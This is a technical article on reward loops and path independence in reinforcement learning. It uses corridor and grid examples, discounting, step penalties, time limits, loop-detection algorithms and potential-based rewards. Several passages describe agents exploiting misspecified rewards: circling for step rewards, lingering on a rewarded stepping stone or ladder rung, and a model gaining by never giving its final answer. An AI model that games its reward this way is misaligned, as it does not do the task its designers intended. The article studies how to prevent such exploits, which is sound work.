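# Reward loops and path dependence in reinforcement learning

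## Rewards, returns and loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In most applications, a person writes the rule that determines this number. For example, the rule might give 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, or an amount proportional to how far a walking robot has moved forward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward large.

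If a route leads back to its starting point and the rewards along it add up to more than zero, the agent can repeat the route for the same gain each time. It may then collect more reward by circling than by finishing the task the designer intended. One can often check whether a reward rule allows this by adding up the rewards around closed routes.

### States, actions and transitions

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability for each possible result of an action in each state, and a reward function, which assigns the numerical rewards. A transition, written (s, a, s′), consists of the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. Consecutive transitions form a path, or trajectory. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives an action, or a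 probability for each action, in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) represents states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them, with several arrows between the same two points where different actions have the same result. A loop is a walk along the arrows that ends in the state where it began. It may be hundreds of transitions long, or just one if an action leaves the agent in the same state.

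"Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that matters for what happens next. Researchers usually extend this assumption to rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let the reward depend on the state, on the state and the action, or on the whole transition, but not on the history before it. Loops matter because of this restriction. A circuit that earns 1 on the first lap also earns 1 on the hundredth, because the reward can't depend on how many laps came before.

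A designer could get around this by including the lap count in the state. But the agent would then pass through different states on its second lap than on its first, so strictly speaking it would not have completed a loop. Whether a path counts as a loop therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

### The return

The total reward along a path is the return. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

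G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. At γ = 0.9 each further move of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value, so that a reward ten moves later counts for about a third as much. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. Where actions have uncertain results, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. "Optimal" is therefore a statement about the reward function, and the designer may well dislike the optimal policy.

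Episodic tasks end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the exit of a maze, after which it earns nothing more. Continuing tasks, such as holding a chemical process at the right temperature, have no natural end. Jenner and colleagues model a terminal state as a state with an arrow back to itself. If every pass along that arrow earns 0, the endless path has the same return as the finished episode, so one formula can cover both kinds of task.

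*Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1*, from a University of Waterloo course, notes that the plain sum of rewards may be infinite in a continuing task. An agent that earns 1 on every move forever and an agent that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so the sum cannot show that the second is doing better. Discounting makes both totals finite. A reward of 1 on every move is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and a reward of 2 is worth twice as much. Another remedy is to compare policies by their average reward per move.

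An episodic task ends only if the agent reaches a terminal state. An agent that goes round a loop forever never reaches one, so the sum of its rewards can be infinite even in an episodic task.

### A corridor with a goal at one end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered by their distance from the goal, which is cell 0. The agent starts in cell 3, with more cells behind it, and each step takes it one cell toward the goal or one cell away. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. To guide the agent, the designer also gives it 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step away, so the step that reaches the goal earns 11 in total.

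Adding this extra reward is reasonable. If the agent were rewarded only at the goal and started by moving at random, it would learn nothing until it happened to get there, which could take a long time in a long corridor. The extra reward gives it information on every move. It also seems to give the agent no reason to walk the wrong way, since doing so is not rewarded.

Without discounting, the direct walk earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13. If the agent first steps back to cell 4, which earns 0, and then forward to cell 3, which earns 1, it is back where it started with a reward of 1 already collected. If it then walks to the goal, its return is 14. If it makes this round trip n times before walking to the goal, its return is 13 + n. After 13 round trips, or 26 moves, it has earned as much as it would from the entire direct walk, and it can still collect the 10 at the goal.

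No policy is optimal here in the ordinary sense, because the agent could always earn more by making one more round before it finishes. A larger reward for reaching the goal doesn't change this. If the goal is worth 1,000, the direct walk earns 1,003, and n rounds still add n. The gain comes entirely from the agent earning more for a step toward the goal than it loses for the step that undoes it. With γ below 1, later rounds are worth less, and whether circling beats finishing depends on how close γ is to 1.

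### Rewarding a place, a move or an outcome

"Reward the agent for progress" can mean several things, and people who agree on the phrase may write down quite different functions.

A state reward is a number the agent collects each time it visits a given state. The Waterloo lecture uses this form for simplicity, with R(s) as the reward for entering state s. A transition reward is a number the agent collects for making a particular move, as in the corridor. A final-state utility is a number assigned to the state where the agent ends up, and it counts once, regardless of how the agent got there.

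In the corridor, let the state reward be 1 for cell 2, 2 for cell 1, 10 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. Let the final-state utility be 10 for the goal and 0 for every other cell. The agent now has one more action, waiting, which earns no transition reward because it brings the agent no closer to the goal. The undiscounted totals are as follows.

| What the agent does | State reward | Transition reward | Final-state utility |
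|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Turns back once at cell 1, then finishes | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Walks to cell 1 and waits there for ten moves | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The state reward and the transition reward give the same total on the direct walk, so a designer who tested only good behaviour would see no difference between them. The totals differ once the agent delays. Waiting in cell 1 is a loop of one transition, and under the state reward it earns 2 every time.

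*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example of this kind of waiting. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, worth −1, and from the stepping stone it can reach the real goal, worth some large number M. After the goal it returns to the common state and typically waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose the reward function gives the stepping stone M/20 instead of −1, perhaps because whoever supplied the rewards valued it for what it leads to. For illustration, let M be 1,000 and let a full round trip take about 100 moves. The round trip then earns 1,050, or about 10.5 per move, while staying on the stepping stone earns 50 per move, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per move forever, which is the worst any policy can do in this task.

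The example depends on the goal being hard to revisit. If the round trip took only ten moves, the agent would average a reward of 105 per move by making it, and so it would make the trip. The error in the reward function is still easy to make. Being on the stepping stone is a good sign, but a state reward gives the agent more reward at every step it stays there.

One alternative is to reward the change in progress at each step. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) do this in *ViStep-RL*, which trains AI models on long visual tasks where the model inspects images, calls tools and stores notes for later use. After each action, a checking program calculates the share of the task's subgoals that the model has established with valid evidence, and the model is rewarded for the change in that share since the previous step. Suppose a subgoal makes up a quarter of the task, and the model establishes it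 at step 5 of a 20-step episode and keeps it. The subgoal earns a quarter in total. If the reward were equal to the current share instead, the subgoal would add a quarter at each of the 16 steps from step 5 to step 20, for a total of 4. When changes are rewarded, losing the subgoal and later regaining it adds nothing, because the two changes cancel.

On 500 test episodes, the change-based reward raised the rate of full completion by a modest 3.2 percentage points over the other reward. One likely reason the difference was small is that every episode had a fixed budget of actions, which limits how much a model can gain by holding on to what it has.

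The transition form is more general. Any reward for entering a state is also a transition reward, with the same value whichever state the agent came from. But some transition rewards can't be expressed as rewards for entering a state. In the corridor, the agent earns 1 for entering cell 3 from cell 4 and 0 for entering it from cell 2, so a single number can't represent the reward for entering cell 3.

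Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) distinguishes reward, which an agent receives as it goes along, from a utility function, which ranks states of the world. The agent never receives utility and can only make some states more likely than others. The post recommends utility functions when the designer knows the ideal outcome, and reward functions when the designer knows good local moves. The corridor reward clearly fits the second case, since each step toward the goal is the right one. The problem appears only when the rewards for those steps are added up.

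An agent whose utility depends only on the final state still chooses its earlier actions for their effect on that state. The post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses such a utility and focuses on agents that make early decisions in order to influence a state far in the future. This kind of utility does not depend on the route. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) illustrate the distinction with sports. Only the result matters in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, while judges score the whole performance in gymnastics, figure skating and diving. In the corridor, an agent with the final-state utility gains nothing by going back and forth. Without discounting, it also loses nothing, as long as it eventually reaches the goal.

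Over a fixed number of moves, any reward function defines a utility function that gives each possible world the sum of the rewards along its history. Armstrong's worlds contain the agent's full history, so a utility function over them can depend on the number of laps, just as total reward can. In the narrower sense of "state", a final-state utility depends only on where the agent ends up.

### Which reward functions allow it?

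The corridor reward and the change-based reward of Chen and colleagues both assign numbers to transitions and try to reward progress at every step. But only the corridor reward lets the agent gain by returning to where it was. Apart from deductions for errors, the change-based reward's total over an episode is the final share of subgoals minus the initial share, so a route that ends with the share it began with adds nothing. This raises the question of which reward functions allow a loop with a positive total.

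A walker who returns to the starting point on a hill has gone up exactly as far as down, whatever the route, so no circuit gains any height. This property is called path independence. The corridor reward is more like a circular staircase that always climbs, which is impossible to build but easy to write into a reward function.

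## When a loop pays more than reaching the goal

With γ below 1, circling for ever earns a finite total, so one can compare it directly with the reward for finishing. Suppose a loop takes L moves, and let c be the discounted reward for one round: c = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−1)·r_L. The second round brings the same rewards L moves later, so from the start it is worth γ^L·c. The third is worth γ^(2L)·c, and so on. The sum is a geometric series:

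c + γ^L·c + γ^(2L)·c + … = c / (1 − γ^L)

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for costs. *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018) gives the version for a single rewarding state that the agent keeps returning to by the shortest loop.

In the corridor, an agent in cell 1 can enter the goal and earn 11, or step back to cell 2 and return. The step back earns 0 and the return earns 1, so c = γ and L = 2, and repeating the loop forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 11 when γ is above about 0.956. At γ = 0.95 the loop is worth 9.74, so the agent enters the goal, but at γ = 0.96 it is worth 12.24, so the agent keeps circling.

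The best plan here is either to finish at once or to circle forever. Making a few rounds before finishing is equally good only if those two plans tie. If V is the value of circling forever, then n round trips followed by the goal are worth (1 − γ^(2n))·V + γ^(2n)·11, a weighted average of V and 11, the value of finishing at once. Each further round moves this average closer to V, which helps only if V is greater than 11. A tiny increase in γ can therefore change the best plan from finishing at once to never finishing.

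As γ approaches 1, the denominator 1 − γ^L approaches 0 and the value of any positive loop grows without limit. At γ = 1, any positive loop the agent can reach is therefore worth more than any finite prize, if the task ends at the goal.

Circling earns more in the corridor because reaching the goal stops the reward. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022), an agent searches a 40-metre square for mailboxes. In the version without an end, a new mailbox appears whenever the agent finds one. The agent earns 1 for a move that brings it nearer and 100 for a find, and loses nothing for moving away. This is the same reward as in the corridor, but here circling has no advantage, because an agent that heads straight for each mailbox earns 1 on every move plus the 100s, and no way of circling earns more than 1 per move.

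### Larger prizes, step costs and time limits

The table shows two fixes for the corridor, each applied separately. In the last column, the prize stays at 10 and the agent is penalized for every move, including the final one.

| γ | Value of circling for ever from cell 1 | Finishing pays more if the prize exceeds | Finishing pays more if the cost per move exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.74 | 8.74 | 0 (no cost needed) |
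| 0.96 | 12.24 | 11.24 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 48.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 499.75 | 498.75 | 0.49 |
| 1 | no limit | no prize is enough | 0.50 |

For a given γ, a large enough prize makes reaching the goal worth more than the loop, but a designer who later raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps to make the agent plan further ahead, needs a prize ten times as large. The prize must also be larger if it is farther away. If an agent at γ = 0.99 can join a loop worth 50, and the prize is 100 moves away with nothing to earn on the way, discounting reduces the prize to 37% of its value, so it has to exceed about 137 to be worth more than the loop. At 300 moves, it has to exceed about 1,000.

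A prize can also be too large. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to its starting point after each success and is judged by its average cost per move, with the prize counting as a negative cost. They show that the prize must be large enough to make reaching the goal better than the best loop that avoids it, but that a larger prize may change which route to the goal is best. For example, one route might cost 10 and take 20 moves, while another costs 15 and takes 10. With a prize of 18, the first route has an average net gain of 0.4 per move and the second 0.3. With a prize of 30, the averages are 1.0 and 1.5, so the robot switches to the second route, where it collects the prize more often.

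A penalty on each move reduces the reward from the loop itself, and unlike a prize it can work at γ = 1. A penalty of c per move takes 2c off every round trip in the corridor, so any c above 0.5 makes the round trip a net loss. In general, the penalty has to exceed the average reward per move of the best loop, which the designer may not know about. But too large a penalty can make ending the episode early better than reaching the goal. If cell 40 has a trapdoor that ends the episode with no prize, and the penalty is 2 per move, each step toward the goal nets −1. Without discounting, an agent in cell 39 would then end up with −29 by walking to the goal and −2 by dropping through the trapdoor.

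Step penalties can fail even when every loop loses reward. Georgiev and colleagues give an example of a corridor with six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and the goal in cell 5. Each move from cell x carries a penalty of x + 1, so the walk from cell 0 totals 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. In cell 0 the agent can instead push against the wall, with a penalty of 1 each time. Without discounting, pushing forever adds up to an infinite penalty. With discounting, the total is 1/(1 − γ), while the walk totals 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 these totals are 10 and 11.4, so the agent stays at the wall. The walk has the smaller penalty only when γ exceeds about 0.916. Lowering γ stops the circling in the first corridor but causes the idling in this one, so the two need opposite corrections.

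A time limit caps the number of round trips. Suppose γ = 1 and the corridor episode stops after 100 moves. An agent that starts in cell 3 and knows how many moves remain does best to make 48 round trips, which take 96 moves and bring it no closer to the goal, and then finish. It reaches the goal on move 99 with 61 points, compared with 13 for going straight there.

An agent without a clock does worse from the designer's point of view. It can't tell its first visit to cell 1 from its fortieth, so a fixed rule must either enter the goal on the first visit, for 13 points, or turn back every time, for 51. Turning back scores more, so the agent never reaches the goal. With a limit below 24 moves, entering the goal would score more than turning back, but an agent starting in cell 30 couldn't finish in time because it needs 30 moves to reach the goal.

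*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a task with two states to isolate the effect of hiding the remaining time from the agent. In the first state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to the second state for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of −1 per move until time runs out. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last move, but an agent that can't see the remaining time can't learn that plan and does best by never jumping. In the paper's tests with simulated robots, an agent with γ = 1 that couldn't see the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

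The time limit also has to count as part of the task during learning, and often it doesn't. Many algorithms estimate the future return from each state. After a move, they adjust the old state's estimate toward the reward just received plus γ times the next state's estimate. *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of Gymnasium, a software library of training environments, advises dropping the next state's estimate when the task itself ends but keeping it when an outside limit interrupts the episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for algorithms that can learn from data gathered under other policies.

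Under that rule, a limit of 100 moves does not lower the estimated value of circling. At γ = 0.96 the agent still compares 12.24 for circling with 11 for reaching the goal, even though no training episode lasts forever. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps and kept the value estimates at the cut-off. The resulting agent hopped for at least a million steps. That is the desired result for a hopping robot, but in the corridor the same method would produce endless circling.

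### Finding positive loops before training

If the designer knows every state and every action has one certain result, the designer can find the loops without training an agent. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in such a task, every policy that picks one fixed action per state ends in a loop. Staying at the goal forever counts as a loop worth 0. The paper also proves that a search for the best average reward can skip loops that pass through any state twice, because such a loop splits into simple loops and its average can't exceed that of the best one.

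Listing all the simple loops is still impractical in most tasks, and standard network algorithms avoid doing so. Just ten states, with arrows in both directions between every pair, contain 1,112,073 simple loops.

As an example, take three states A, B and C and a goal, with these rewards:

- A to B earns 5, and B back to A earns −1.
- B to C earns −2, and C to A earns 2.
- C to the goal earns 10 and ends the episode.

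The direct route from A earns 5 − 2 + 10 = 13. The loop A→B→A earns 4 in two moves, and A→B→C→A earns 5 in three. No arrow leads back from the goal, so the search for loops can exclude the goal.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm looks for the cheapest routes through a network and detects any loop whose total cost is below zero. Reversing the sign of every reward turns positive loops into loops of that kind, with A→B now costing −5, B→A costing 1, and so on. Give each state the number 0. On each pass, for every arrow, add its cost to the previous number of the state it leaves, and lower the number of the state it enters if the sum is smaller. The numbers for A, B and C become

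- −2, −5, 0 after the first pass,
- −4, −7, −3 after the second,
- −6, −9, −5 after the third.

A route through three states that repeats none of them has at most two arrows, so without a negative loop the numbers would stop changing after two passes. They are still falling on the third, so there is a negative loop. We can find it by tracing the last reductions backwards. A's came through the arrow from B, and B's came through the arrow from A, so the loop is A→B→A.

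Bellman–Ford establishes that a positive loop exists and produces one, though not necessarily the most rewarding. Karp (1978) gave a formula for the lowest average cost per arrow of any loop, and Dasdan and Gupta treat the mirror-image problem of the highest average, which is the one that matters for rewards. Pick a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others and return. Let n be the number of states, and let F_k(v) be the highest total reward for getting from the start to state v in exactly k moves. The highest average is then

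λ* = max over v of [ min over k < n of (F_n(v) − F_k(v)) / (n − k) ]

Starting from A, the values of F_k are as follows, with a dash where no route of that length exists.

| Moves (k) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | – |

For state A, the comparisons are (5 − 0)/3 = 1.67 and (5 − 4)/1 = 1, and the smaller is 1. B has only one comparison, (9 − 5)/2 = 2. C is excluded because no three-move route ends there. The larger of 1 and 2 is 2, so λ* = 2. The best three-move route to B, A→B→A→B, adds the two-move loop A→B→A to the one-move route. The three-move loop has a higher total than this loop, 5 against 4, but a lower average per move, 1.67 against 2.

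Karp's method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows, or about 900 for the network with over a million simple loops. It also gives λ*, the value that the penalty per move must exceed, which is 2 here and 0.5 in the corridor. At a penalty of exactly 2, the loop A→B→A nets zero reward, the longer loop loses 1 per round, and the direct route to the goal still earns 7.

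λ* identifies the agent's favourite loop only when γ is close to 1. As *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) notes, the best discounted loop becomes the one with the highest average as the discount factor approaches 1. At a lower γ, the timing of the rewards can matter more. Compare waiting for 1 per move with a two-move loop that earns 0 and then 3. The second has the higher average, 1.5, but below γ = 0.5 the agent does better by waiting.

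Both algorithms need the full map of states and arrows. That is feasible for a grid or a small planning problem, but not for a task whose states are camera images.

### Rewards for being in a state

State rewards can also create positive loops, as in the corridor example where the agent waits in cell 1. If a state has a positive reward and the agent can return to it without losing as much on the way, that state is part of a positive loop. The agent will stay there if it can wait, and may return repeatedly if it has to keep moving. Since every state reward is also a transition reward, Bellman–Ford and Karp's algorithm find these loops too.

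Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a reward equal, at every step, to the current share of completed subgoals. Suppose a task has four equal subgoals, the last being the final answer, and an episode lasts 20 steps. A model that completes the first three at once and never answers collects 0.75 at each step, or 15 in total. A model that progresses evenly and completes the task on step 20 collects 10.5. This comparison is a little unfair because the model that never answers is also faster. If it answered on step 2 and the episode continued, it would collect 19.75. If answering ended the episode, it would collect only 1.75, so it would get more reward by not answering.

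In their training experiment, models rewarded for the current share completed 22.6% of the test episodes, compared with 23.8% for models with no progress reward. The difference is only six episodes out of 500, so it is weak evidence that the state reward did harm, but better evidence that it didn't help.

In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, an agent chooses between moving and staying, and even a small misplaced state reward can ruin the result.

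| State | True reward | Mistaken reward | Result of choosing to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Reaches the stepping stone with probability ε, otherwise remains |
| Stepping stone | −1 | M/20 | Reaches the goal |
| Goal | M | M | Returns to the common state |

A round trip takes 1/ε + 2 moves on average. Marklund and colleagues calculate that always moving earns a true average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per move, the best possible. They also calculate that if the mistaken reward is 0 for the common state and M for the goal, it makes staying on the stepping stone more attractive than always moving when the stepping stone's reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε).

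If M = 20, the mistaken reward is 1. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.2, so the agent stays. It receives 1 per move under the mistaken reward but −1 under the true one, when it could have averaged a true reward of about 0.19. With ε = 1/15, the threshold is 1.25, and the same reward function produces the right behaviour.

Increasing the goal's reward, M, doesn't help in this example. The mistaken reward is a fixed fraction of M, so M cancels out of the comparison. A mistaken reward of M/20 makes the agent linger whenever ε is below 1/19, and at ε = 0.01, M/100 is enough to make it linger.

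To explain why the mistake would grow with the prize, Marklund and colleagues suppose that whoever supplies the reward mixes it with value, meaning the future reward that a state leads to. The stepping stone leads straight to the goal, so its value rises with M, and a reward of M/20 corresponds to mixing in roughly 5% of value. They prove that any fixed proportion of value, however small, makes the agent linger if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state task, and they expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real tasks.

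The mixing can arise unintentionally. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people compare only the rewards within each stretch. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Under that assumption, a person would be indifferent between two paths that both stop short of the treasure, but a real person would probably prefer the path that gets closer. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single moves by where they lead, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state task, the agent then lingers for every ε below 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), a threshold of about 1.08 at ε = 1/15.

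Marklund and colleagues connect the example to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. The player needs the key to complete the level, and completing the level ends the game. The agent can therefore collect the goal's reward only once, but it can collect the rung's reward for as long as it stays there. This corresponds to ε = 0 in the three-state task, where any positive reward for the stepping stone keeps the agent on it.

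## Path independence and anticommutativity

Bellman–Ford and Karp's algorithm search an existing reward function for positive loops. A designer can instead choose a kind of reward function that can't have any. This section assumes γ = 1.

A reward function is path independent if all paths from one state to another earn the same total. It is anticommutative if moving from A to B earns the negative of what moving from B to A earns. The corridor reward has neither property, because a step toward the goal earns 1 and the step back earns 0. If the designer changes that 0 to −1, the reward has both. The agent then earns 13 for getting from cell 3 to the goal, however often it turns back on the way.

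In a corridor, a reward is path-independent exactly when it is anticommutative. On a map that contains a ring, an anticommutative reward can still be path-dependent, so an agent can accumulate reward by circling the ring repeatedly.

### Loops, routes and potentials

Suppose the agent can get from every state to every other state. Path independence then holds exactly when every loop earns zero. It also holds exactly when there is a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, such that every transition earns the change in that number:

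R(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof goes round in a circle. Start with a reward that has a potential. A path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ earns

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The numbers for the states in between cancel on a path of any length, so the total depends only on the first and last states. The reward is therefore path independent.

If a reward is path independent, every loop earns a total of zero. Path independence means that paths with the same start and end earn the same total, and a loop has the same start and end as the path with no moves, which earns zero.

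Now suppose only that the total reward around every loop is zero. Take two paths P and Q from x to y, and any path W from y back to x. P followed by W is a loop, so the total reward along P is the negative of the total along W. The same is true of Q, so P and Q have the same total reward. The reward is therefore path independent.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct a potential for a path-independent reward by adding up rewards. They fix a state s₀, set Φ(s₀) = 0, and define Φ(s) for any other state s as the total reward along any path from s₀ to s. Path independence ensures that every such path gives the same total. If a transition from s to s′ earns r, then a path from s₀ to s followed by this transition is a path from s₀ to s′ that earns Φ(s) + r. By definition that total is Φ(s′), so r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as required of a potential.

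In the repaired corridor, starting the construction from cell 3 assigns 0 to cell 3, 1 to cell 2, 2 to cell 1, 13 to the goal and −1 to cell 4. Starting from another cell would add the same constant to every number, so the differences between them would stay the same. In the progress reward of Chen and colleagues, ignoring deductions for errors, the potential is the share of subgoals the model has completed.

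Path independence has some consequences that are easy to check. An action that leaves the state unchanged, such as waiting or pushing against a wall, must earn a reward of 0. Jenner and colleagues point out that two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state must earn the same reward. A path-independent reward therefore can't penalize a robot more for running to the door than for walking there, unless the state includes something that running changes, such as the battery level.

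### Going back the way one came

Path independence implies anticommutativity wherever the agent can undo a move. Going from A to B and back has the same start and end as staying at A, which earns 0, so the rewards for the two moves must cancel. If the agent can't step straight back from B but can return by a longer route, the rewards along that route must add up to the negative of the reward for the step from A to B.

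An anticommutative reward is not always path-independent. An example is a two-by-two grid with no goal, where each clockwise move earns 1 and each anticlockwise move earns −1. Reversing a move cancels its reward, so the reward is anticommutative. But four clockwise moves return the agent to its starting cell with a total reward of 4, and it can repeat this loop indefinitely.

Different routes between the same two cells also earn different totals here. From the top left cell to the bottom right one, the agent earns 2 by going clockwise and −2 by going anticlockwise. The gap of 4 is the reward for a full round. The same gap appears when we try to construct a potential. If the top left cell has potential 0, then the top right must have 1, the bottom right 2 and the bottom left 3, but one more clockwise move would require the top left cell to have 4 instead of 0.

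A designer who fixes the corridor by making each backward step lose what a forward step earns could easily make this mistake by applying the same rule everywhere. The rule works on a grid if "forward" means closer to the goal, because the reward is then a difference of distances. It can fail if "forward" means following arrows painted on the floor, because the arrows may form a loop.

Anticommutativity alone rules out most rewards for being in a state. Suppose an agent on a grid earns a fixed reward for entering each cell. Stepping from A to B and back earns the reward for B plus the reward for A. This sum must be 0, so neighbouring cells need opposite rewards. The rewards must therefore form a chessboard pattern, such as 2 for every black cell and −2 for every white one. If the agent can also wait in each cell, all the rewards must be 0.

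### Which loops to check

A designer doesn't have to check every loop. A few are enough, and how few depends on the shape of the map.

On a tree, which is a map whose branches never rejoin, anticommutativity guarantees path independence. When a loop reaches its farthest point from the start, the agent must enter and leave that point by the same connection, since every other connection there leads farther away. The rewards for those two moves cancel, so removing them leaves a shorter loop with the same total reward. Repeating this step eventually removes every move, so the original loop's total reward is zero. The corridor is a tree with a single branch, which is why penalizing backward steps was enough to fix it.

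The smallest loops on an open grid that don't retrace their steps are the unit squares, each with four cells at its corners. If the reward is anticommutative and every unit square earns zero, then every loop on the grid earns zero. This is because the total for a larger loop is the sum of the totals for the squares inside it, all taken clockwise. Each connection inside the loop borders two squares, so the sum includes a move along it in each direction, and these two moves cancel. Only the moves along the loop itself remain.

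Each square inside a large loop has to be checked separately, because the rewards around the squares can cancel. If an agent earns 4 going clockwise around one square and −4 going clockwise around its neighbour, it earns 0 going around the loop that encloses both, but it can still profit by circling the first square clockwise.

When a grid has walls, checking every unit square may not be enough. If a wall blocks the centre of a 3×3 grid, the eight remaining cells form a ring. Every unit square had the centre as a corner, so there are none left to check. Yet if clockwise moves earn 1 and anticlockwise moves earn −1, a clockwise lap earns 8, which can be detected only by checking the ring itself.

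The same thing happens on larger maps where many squares remain. Suppose a designer wants a robot to patrol around a pillar and rewards it for the clockwise change in its direction as seen from the pillar, in degrees. When the robot circles a unit square of open floor, the clockwise and counterclockwise changes cancel, so it earns zero, but it earns 360 for each clockwise lap around the pillar. Here the designer wants laps, but a designer could add a similar reward to a task that has a goal without noticing that it rewards laps.

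If all the open squares earn zero, it is enough to check one loop around each enclosed wall. Any two clockwise loops that go once around the same wall, and no other, earn the same reward, because the floor between them consists of squares that earn zero. A wall joined to the outer edge of the grid needs no check, because the agent can't go around it.

Jenner and colleagues define a local check for maps of any shape, which compares two-move routes with the same start and end. On a grid, comparing right then down with down then right checks a unit square. They prove that these comparisons are sufficient if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that meet again. The theorem assumes γ below 1 and would be false without discounting. In the ring of eight cells, any two moves from the same cell can be followed by steps back to that cell, and the only two-move routes to compare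 are steps out and back. These routes all earn 0, while a full trip around the ring earns 8.

When actions are continuous, the squares shrink to points and the check becomes a condition on derivatives. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) needs this condition because its method learns, for each possible action, the direction in which the reward rises fastest. In two dimensions, the condition is ∂u/∂y = ∂v/∂x, where u and v are the horizontal and vertical parts of that direction. An ordinary neural network can learn directions that violate this condition, and then no reward function fits them. The paper therefore restricts the network to directions that come from a potential.

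### Counting the checks

If the map is in one piece, the number of loops to check is 1 plus the number of connections minus the number of states. A pair of opposite moves counts as one connection, assuming the designer has already confirmed that their rewards cancel.

The formula comes from constructing the potential Φ. A set of connections that links all the states without closing a loop always has one fewer connection than there are states. Once Φ is set to 0 at any one state, the rewards on these connections determine it at all the others. Each remaining connection closes exactly one loop with them, and the total reward around that loop is zero exactly when the reward on the remaining connection equals the difference in Φ between its ends. If this holds for every remaining connection, every reward is a difference in potential, and the total reward around any loop is zero.

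| Map | States | Connections | Loops to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine cells | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 2×2 grid | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3×3 grid | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 3×3 grid with its centre blocked | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 5×5 grid with its centre blocked | 24 | 36 | 13 |
| Ten states, every pair connected | 10 | 45 | 36 |

For the 3×3 grid, the four loops can be the four unit squares. The grid has 13 simple loops (counting each in one direction only), and the other nine are the boundaries of two, three or four squares joined together. On the 5×5 grid with a blocked centre, 12 of the 13 checks are unit squares and the last is a loop around the wall.

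The ten-state map has 1,112,073 simple loops. If the moves cancel in each of the 45 pairs and 36 further loops earn zero, then all the loops earn zero. Each of the 36 checks is a single subtraction once Φ is known, but the method, like Bellman–Ford, needs the full map.

### One-way moves

Anticommutativity doesn't restrict moves that the agent can't undo, and such moves can make a reward safer. Jenner and colleagues use a 2×2 grid in which the agent can't move between the two cells on the left and can move down, but not up, on the right. The agent can't complete a round of this grid, so the clockwise reward from before becomes path independent, with potentials of 0 for the top left cell, 1 for the top right, 2 for the bottom right and 3 for the bottom left.

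The equivalence between zero loops and path independence no longer holds, however. Its proof used a path W back from y to x, which may not exist. Suppose two one-way roads lead from a start to an exit, one earning 5 and the other 3. The map has no loops, so no loop earns anything, but the total reward depends on the route. An agent will take the better road and finish. A designer who is only worried about circling needs to consider only the loops that the agent can complete, so for that designer a reward like this is harmless.

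Constructing a potential also requires some state from which the agent can reach all the others, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume. Without one, a reward can be path independent and still have no potential. Let X and Y be two possible starting states, each with a one-way move to exit 1 and another to exit 2. The move from X to exit 1 earns 1 and the other three moves earn 0. No two states have more than one path between them, so the reward is path independent. But exit 1's potential would have to be 1 higher than exit 2's to match the rewards from X, and equal to it to match the rewards from Y.
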